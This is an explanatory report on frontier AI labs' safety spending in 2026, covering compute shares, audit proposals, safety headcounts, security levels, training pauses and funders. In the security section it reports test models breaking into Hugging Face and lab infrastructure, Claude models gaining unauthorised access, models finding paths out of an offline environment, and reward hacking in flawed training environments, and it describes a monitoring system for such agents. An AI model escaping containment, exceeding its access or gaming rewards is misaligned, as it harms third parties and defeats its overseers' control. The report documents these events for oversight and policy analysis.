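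Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute in late 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If the equivalent of 50,000 H100s was used for safety, safety's share could be 2 to 5 percent. Epoch AI is similarly unsure about Meta's AI lab, and thinks xAI, which it lists as SpaceXAI, was probably fifth among the leading labs. Nobody can say whether Anthropic's 6 percent is high or low for the industry until these companies publish their figures.

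### How an auditor could check the figures

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chips are expensive physical objects that leave records of what they run. But Anthropic produced the 6 percent figure itself, and rivals and regulators cannot yet confirm it.

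*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for tracking how much compute AI companies use to improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen, who both work with the AI Futures Project, want to slow down AI development by limiting that compute. Companies would first log every job on their chips, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran, and what data it used. They would convert usage on different chips into a common unit, then use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. About every two weeks they would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify them.

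Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with an imaginary company. The blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026), also shows the company after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
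| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The columns don't quite reach 100 percent, apparently because the chart shows separately a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. None of these numbers describes a real company. But in the "before" column, research outside capabilities takes 4 of the 68 parts of research compute, or 6 percent, the same as Anthropic's estimate for safety. In the "after" column it takes 37 percent. Its compute less than triples, but its share rises sixfold because capability research shrinks, a difference that an auditor would miss by reporting only the share.

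The proposal counts any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defends this approach. Companies would have a reason to relabel capability research to avoid the limit, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape. They also ignore activities that use little compute. Both choices suit a cap on capability work, but they measure safety spending poorly because they leave out much dual-purpose work. A regulator who wanted to know whether safety was keeping pace would need a separate category for mixed projects.

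Relabelling capability work as something else is one of the easier forms of deception to catch. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects labelled non-capability, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capability work, 30 random picks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

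Hidden compute is harder to detect. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that an auditor has to verify both that the chips in view are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. A company could rent chips elsewhere or use another company's models for its research. The auditor therefore needs an inventory of all the company's compute and a record of how the company uses it.

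Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit an auditor's error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, an audit could confirm a cut in capability research from 64 to 19 percent, but not a rise in safety research from 4 to 5 percent, because the possible error is larger than the entire safety share. Auditing would probably work better for detecting large shifts than for tracking the safety share from year to year. Errors should be smaller for honest companies, but the public would have to know which companies were honest.

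Penalties for false reports would help. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law requires, and later move them into financial reports, where false statements carry more legal risk. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

Confidentiality could limit what the public learns even from an honest audit. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, so readers knew which conclusions they had to take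 on trust. A compute audit might need fewer redactions because a few percentages reveal less about research methods, though a list of sampled projects could reveal a lot.

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as its compute allocation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun, and proposes a law requiring auditing and embedded evaluators at frontier labs. If the evaluators repeated the July measurement every few months with the same definitions, they would produce the first time series on safety's share of compute at any frontier lab.

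## Safety staff at AI companies

AI companies rarely say how many of their employees work on safety. Most public figures come from outsiders, who disagree about which jobs to include.

### Two outside counts

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to the summary, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

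*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives much smaller numbers. McAleese looked at team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation.

| Company | McAleese, 2025 | Olson, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | About 170 |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | About 373 |

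Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which implies that it had a little over 4,000 employees in March. On that estimate, safety staff would be just under 5 percent of OpenAI's workforce by Olson's count and less than 0.4 percent by McAleese's.

OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in the months between the two counts, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on technical safety research or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Olson's definition isn't public. Mentat points out that "safety" could cover alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy, and trust and safety, which deals with abuse by users. A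 company with hundreds of millions of users needs many people for trust and safety, which might explain why the two counts differ so much more for OpenAI than for the others.

McAleese's figures are probably too low even for technical research. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese had revised the estimates for past years upward, and inferred that the true current total for the whole field might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate. Doubling the labs' 85 would give 170, still less than half of Olson's count.

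Engineers who work on both safety and capabilities make the total number of safety staff even harder to estimate. McAleese acknowledges that many people at the labs may work on safety some of the time, and that leaving them out could be a significant omission.

### What the companies report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent a survey to nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It asked for the approximate number of full-time technical safety staff, with each person counted once under their main team. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters for harmful requests, from longer-term research.

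Only Z.ai gave a team size in the survey, reporting "10+" for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. The other four companies, including xAI, did not return the survey.

The Index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That fits the report of two or three safety staff there, though the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or is just secretive about what it does.

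For the Index, seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they treat whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. These grades can't replace headcounts, because none of the indicators is the size of the safety staff, and a company could improve its grade by publishing more about its existing work, without hiring anyone.

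### Has safety staff kept pace?

McAleese estimates that the number of people working on technical safety at all organisations, including universities and non-profits, doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. A curve fitted to the figures since 2010 shows growth of 21 percent a year. In response, a reader guessed from another dataset that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If both rates were right, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by 19 to 35 percent in three years.

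However, the 21 percent figure can't show how fast the labs' own teams grew, because McAleese assumed that every organisation has always had its current number of safety staff. The curve therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, when it was a tiny start-up. Almost all the growth in the curve comes from new organisations, and a lab that tripled its safety team would not add to that growth.

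Total staff at the labs has grown much faster than either rate. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so reaching 8,000 by the end of 2026 would mean a tenfold increase in three years. Its safety staff would also have to grow tenfold to keep the same share of the workforce. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is growing that fast, because no two public counts of its safety staff use the same definition.

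Total staff is also a poor basis for comparison, because many new employees work in sales. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the jobs leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up only 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these shares may not match actual hiring, but the shift in openings towards sales is large.

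Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom work on safety. It then hires another 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7 percent) are researchers. If a fifth of the new researchers work on safety, safety researchers fall from 5 percent of all staff to 3.2 percent but remain a fifth of all researchers. The decline would result from hiring outside research, in sales for example, and not from a change in research priorities. Safety researchers as a share of all researchers would be a better measure, but none of the leading labs seems to publish it.

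### OpenAI merges safety into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo quoted by Zeff in Wired. He said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner after training, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement, Chen said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

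Critics objected to the new chain of command. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the executive in charge of research. A safety manager who wants to delay a model may therefore have to persuade the people whose work it would hold up. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

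There are reasonable arguments both for involving safety staff early in a model's development and for keeping them independent. Safety staff who see a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except approve it or object, while those who join earlier can change how researchers train it. But independence matters when staff have to deliver bad news, which is why in 1938 Congress took accident investigation away from the bureau that ran the airways. After 2002, Microsoft combined the two approaches by training its engineers in security and having people outside each product team do the final review.

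A similar dispute followed in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. It said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of products. The Next Web reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. It said that specialists may be more useful working beside the engineers who build the systems, but that no single team would then see all the risks together.

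None of this shows whether OpenAI now spends more or less on safety, and reorganisations like these make it harder to find out. A hypothetical company might move 100 full-time safety staff into product teams, where they spend 60 percent of their time on safety, and ask 200 other engineers to spend 10 percent of their time on it. The number of full-time safety staff would fall from 100 to zero, while the number of people with any safety duties would triple to 300. The amount of safety work would fall by a fifth, to the equivalent of 80 full-time staff.

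### What departures can show

Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). In early 2026, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned that July.

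Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes public departures from both companies in the same week in February.

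These departures are evidence of how well the companies keep their safety staff, but only weak evidence about their budgets. A team of 30 that loses 15 people and replaces them costs about as much as before, though it has much less experience. Departures also make news more often than hiring does. Someone who leaves one lab may also join another. In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head its Preparedness team, which reduced Anthropic's staff by one but didn't change the total for the two companies.

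It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety staff leave more often than its other employees. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes the summer's safety departures alongside those of the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy. A source told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders before selling shares to the public. We can't tell whether safety staff are unusually likely to leave without yearly departure rates for them and for other researchers, and neither rate is public.

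The reasons people give for leaving can still matter. Leike's 2024 complaint about compute was useful evidence because it described a specific shortage. A departure over strategy, or for a better job, is much weaker evidence about spending.

### Counting publications

Published research offers another way to estimate safety's share of the work. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts start in 2016, the Anthropic posts in 2021 and the DeepMind index in 2023. Finke had an AI model estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then used a statistical model to estimate how safety's share had changed at each company.

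The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, but acknowledged that its share might have fallen only because its capability teams started publishing more.

Readers found a serious gap in the Anthropic data. The company publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. The omission lowers Anthropic's measured safety share and could produce a false decline if safety researchers moved more posts to that blog over time. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

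The other main objection is that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had expected labs to publish successful results after about six months, but a reader replied that they seldom do. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes all the safety work but only 10 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. If the lab publishes 40 capability projects the next year, safety's share of publications drops to a fifth even if its research stays the same.

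Comparisons between companies have other problems. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. OpenAI's 59 posts amount to about six a year, so one or two more safety posts can change its share a lot. Each publication also counts the same, whether it took two people a week or twenty people a year. Finke suggests weighting papers by the number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to staff time.

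In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 academic papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. About one in eight (1,178) were on safety and reliability. The sample includes papers from leading universities as well as five large AI companies, so that share doesn't describe the companies alone. Reliability is also a broad category and includes work customers will pay for. Both counts are decent evidence of what researchers choose to share, but neither can show whether safety staffing has kept pace.

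### When AI does the research

Headcounts will become a less useful measure as AI does more of the research, including safety research. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams and projects.

If AI agents can do this work well, a few people could do much more of it. Agents would probably help most with problems researchers can measure, because an agent can then try a method, check the score and try again. They may help much less with problems nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions.

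The same agents can speed up capability research, which has plenty of measurable goals. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers. It then adds agents that do as much work as 10,000 researchers and assigns 6 percent of the agents to safety, the same as safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in July. Safety now has the equivalent of 700 researchers out of 11,000, so its share of the work has fallen from 10 percent to 6.4 percent, even though its share of the staff hasn't changed.

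To restore safety's 10 percent share of the work, the lab would have to hire more than 400 safety researchers or reassign 4 percent of the agents to safety. With enough automation, safety's share of research labour therefore depends mostly on how a company divides its compute.

Staff would still matter for choosing problems and checking the agents' results. Companies could record how many hours their researchers spend on safety, on capabilities and on supervising agents in each field. This would also count part-time safety work, which headcounts miss. If agents produced ten times as many safety results while the hours spent checking them stayed the same, each result would get a tenth of the checking time on average.

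## Security work and delayed training at AI companies in 2026

When a company's protection falls behind, it can spend more on protection or slow down the work that needs protecting. OpenAI and Anthropic did both in 2026. Their spending on protection therefore understates what they gave up for it, because the cost of a delay doesn't appear in a safety budget. For example, if a new model will be ready in four months and its safeguards in six, a company can add staff to finish the safeguards two months sooner or release the model two months later. The delay may cost more than the extra staff.

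### What it takes to protect a model

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out what companies would need to do to prevent this. It describes 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, based on the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

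| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A more capable model attracts stronger attackers, so a company may have to move up a security level even if it has no more files to guard. Some precautions are cheap, such as moving all model weights to data centres, which would leave fewer places to defend. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

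A company's research methods are harder to protect than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some methods. The cost of protecting a method probably grows with the number of people who know it.

Frontier labs don't seem to publish their total security budgets or staff, so we can't compare the share they devote to security with the shares that ordinary companies report in surveys. They have released only partial figures, mostly after their models broke into other people's computers.

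### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, often while running code and using tools, which gives it chances to do damage.

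OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it had found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

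OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total, only an estimate of the cost of its new monitoring system. In this system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

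This monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies a lot from one kind of work to another. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It doesn't cover pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

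Monitoring therefore takes much less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute goes to the monitored inference. If it were a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2 percent, and if it were half, 10 percent. On a compute budget of $50 billion, 2 percent would be $1 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, an unrelated figure, would amount to in 2026.

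One advantage of the monitoring cost over the pledge is that it grows with the work. If OpenAI triples the amount of monitored inference, it also has to triple its spending on monitoring, unless it finds a cheaper method or monitors less of the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring, so the company has a financial reason to make it cheaper, which could mean better detectors or weaker ones.

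### Where the chips went

A pause on one model doesn't necessarily reduce total capability research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the Astra-class share of the chips fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

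The earlier shutdown had more effect. OpenAI reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, but gives no figure. From then until 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments, a small part of OpenAI's total, went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the pause in its largest training run. Three days after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

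On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The report doesn't say which training runs resumed, but they probably include the one OpenAI had put on hold, or a successor to it. If that run restarted then, the hold had lasted at least nine weeks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had moved training into an offline environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found some, including new paths to the internet, so the delay gave OpenAI time to find weaknesses.

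### Anthropic's work before and after the summer

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with rewards for success, faster than it could check them. Some had flaws that let a model earn its reward by cheating. People had to review every environment that the automated checks flagged, and they couldn't keep up.

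In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and fixed them before using those environments again. To see what the checks were preventing, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In hacking simulations, that model would attack other companies' systems to get a high score. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic ran this test on its own models, but the result is still decent evidence that the checks were worthwhile.

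That month the company also began a security drive, because it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet assigned security goals before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 38 person-years of work.

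Anthropic started both efforts before any public incident, but it had given little attention to monitoring tests run by outside organisations, which was an important weakness. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. It then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts.

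On 19 August Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Public announcements therefore don't always reveal when labs slow down.

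### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a broader slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention "has time to keep up". His first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

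Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety work lagged partly because earlier models gave researchers too little to study. The argument applies better to alignment than to security, since companies knew how to isolate a computer from the internet long before 2026.

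In November METR provided outside evidence for Amodei's first reason. It compared recent progress at Anthropic with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and one that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

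AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear right answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

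Safety work can fall behind when capabilities advance faster, even if safety's share of spending stays the same. Suppose each step in capability requires six months of safety work, and the time between steps falls from six months to three. After a year, the safety team will be two steps behind unless it also works twice as fast. AI can speed up safety research too, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

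Warning systems can also lag, so a company that waits for a warning before spending more on protection may start too late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

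### Six weeks' delay, or two or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the start moved from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

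In the preceding months, Anthropic had also indefinitely transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others were about to follow. If 100 of them stay for five months, they will contribute 500 person-months, compared with 450 from the 150 engineers who worked for three months.

Moving researchers from capability to safety work changes the balance between the two more than hiring the same number for safety does. If a lab with 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers hired another 100 for safety, safety's share of researchers would rise from 10 to 18 percent. Transferring 100 from capability research instead would raise it to 20 percent, slow capability work and avoid the wait for new recruits.

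The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas on smaller models, so the big run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November, which recovers much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities will be postponed.

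The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. The table shows Lifland's median estimates, assuming companies apply the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
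| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed only one pretraining run. The estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, OpenAI's chip figures support the group's reasoning, because OpenAI researchers quickly found other work for the chips they couldn't use on Astra.

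Two or three days is a poor measure of how much the delay helps security, however. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet, so the company's security staff get the full six weeks to prepare. The delay could do a lot to protect that one model while barely slowing the field.

### A fast response, or another wait for an incident?

The AI companies responded quickly to the summer's incidents. OpenAI shut down part of its training system as soon as it discovered the damage, and four weeks later it had a new monitoring system whose cost it could estimate. By comparison, Microsoft took four months after the Nimda worm to make security its highest priority, and Congress took two years after Bhopal to pass even a law on public information.

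But a company can change its practices much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Union Carbide also improved its West Virginia plant without waiting for new rules, and in November 2026 Amodei was still only proposing a federal AI law. In aviation, though, Congress acted quickly, funding dozens of new radars within weeks of the Grand Canyon collision. The AI companies' advantage may be that they can reassign chips and install software in days, while radars take years to build.

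OpenAI's response was also mostly reactive. It already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not all the training and other runs in which models used tools. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but asked companies to act "proactively" next time.

The view that companies waited for an incident before acting fits OpenAI well but Anthropic only in part. Anthropic's April work came before the incidents, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the November delay, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, he had named the Hugging Face breach in September as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so the delay was only partly independent of the breach.

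The incident the companies waited for before acting was also much milder than those in the older industries. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. If companies keep responding this strongly to near misses, they could close gaps in protection before people die. But one summer is too short to show that they will, and pauses are easier to end than new laws or permanent budgets.

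### Can one lab slow down alone?

Many people at AI companies think competition limits how much any one company can slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, added that slowing down would give people time to make AI go well, but that nobody is willing to stop alone.

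AI companies can delay training for short periods without an agreement to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced its November delay. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours about an encryption breakthrough were circulating. It does suggest that a company that had just raised $81 billion from investors could afford a six-week delay.

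A delay of a year or two would be much harder, because a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival can wait six weeks and stay ahead, but would fall behind if it waited a year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's view that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed number of weeks. According to Axios, market pressure will help determine how long they take.

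Amodei thinks a careful company can influence its rivals even without an agreement. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This would support the racing model in which one lab's believable promise to slow down makes its rivals slow down too. The summer's pauses are poor evidence for that model, though, because both companies that paused had just had incidents of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to develop AI faster while pushing them to adopt better practices.

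Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between rival AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between competitors. Lifland doubts that coordination within the United States would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause research and the government to seek an international deal. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

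Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time to install serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. OpenAI's chip figures suggest that verification would have to cover all of a company's models, including those it hasn't paused.

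## Philanthropic and government money for AI safety

Foundations, wealthy individuals and governments also pay for AI safety, mostly at non-profits, universities and public institutes. They spend very little on it compared with what companies invest in AI, but private giving has recently grown faster than that investment.

### The main private funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

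The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimated in mid-2026 what each funder gives to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
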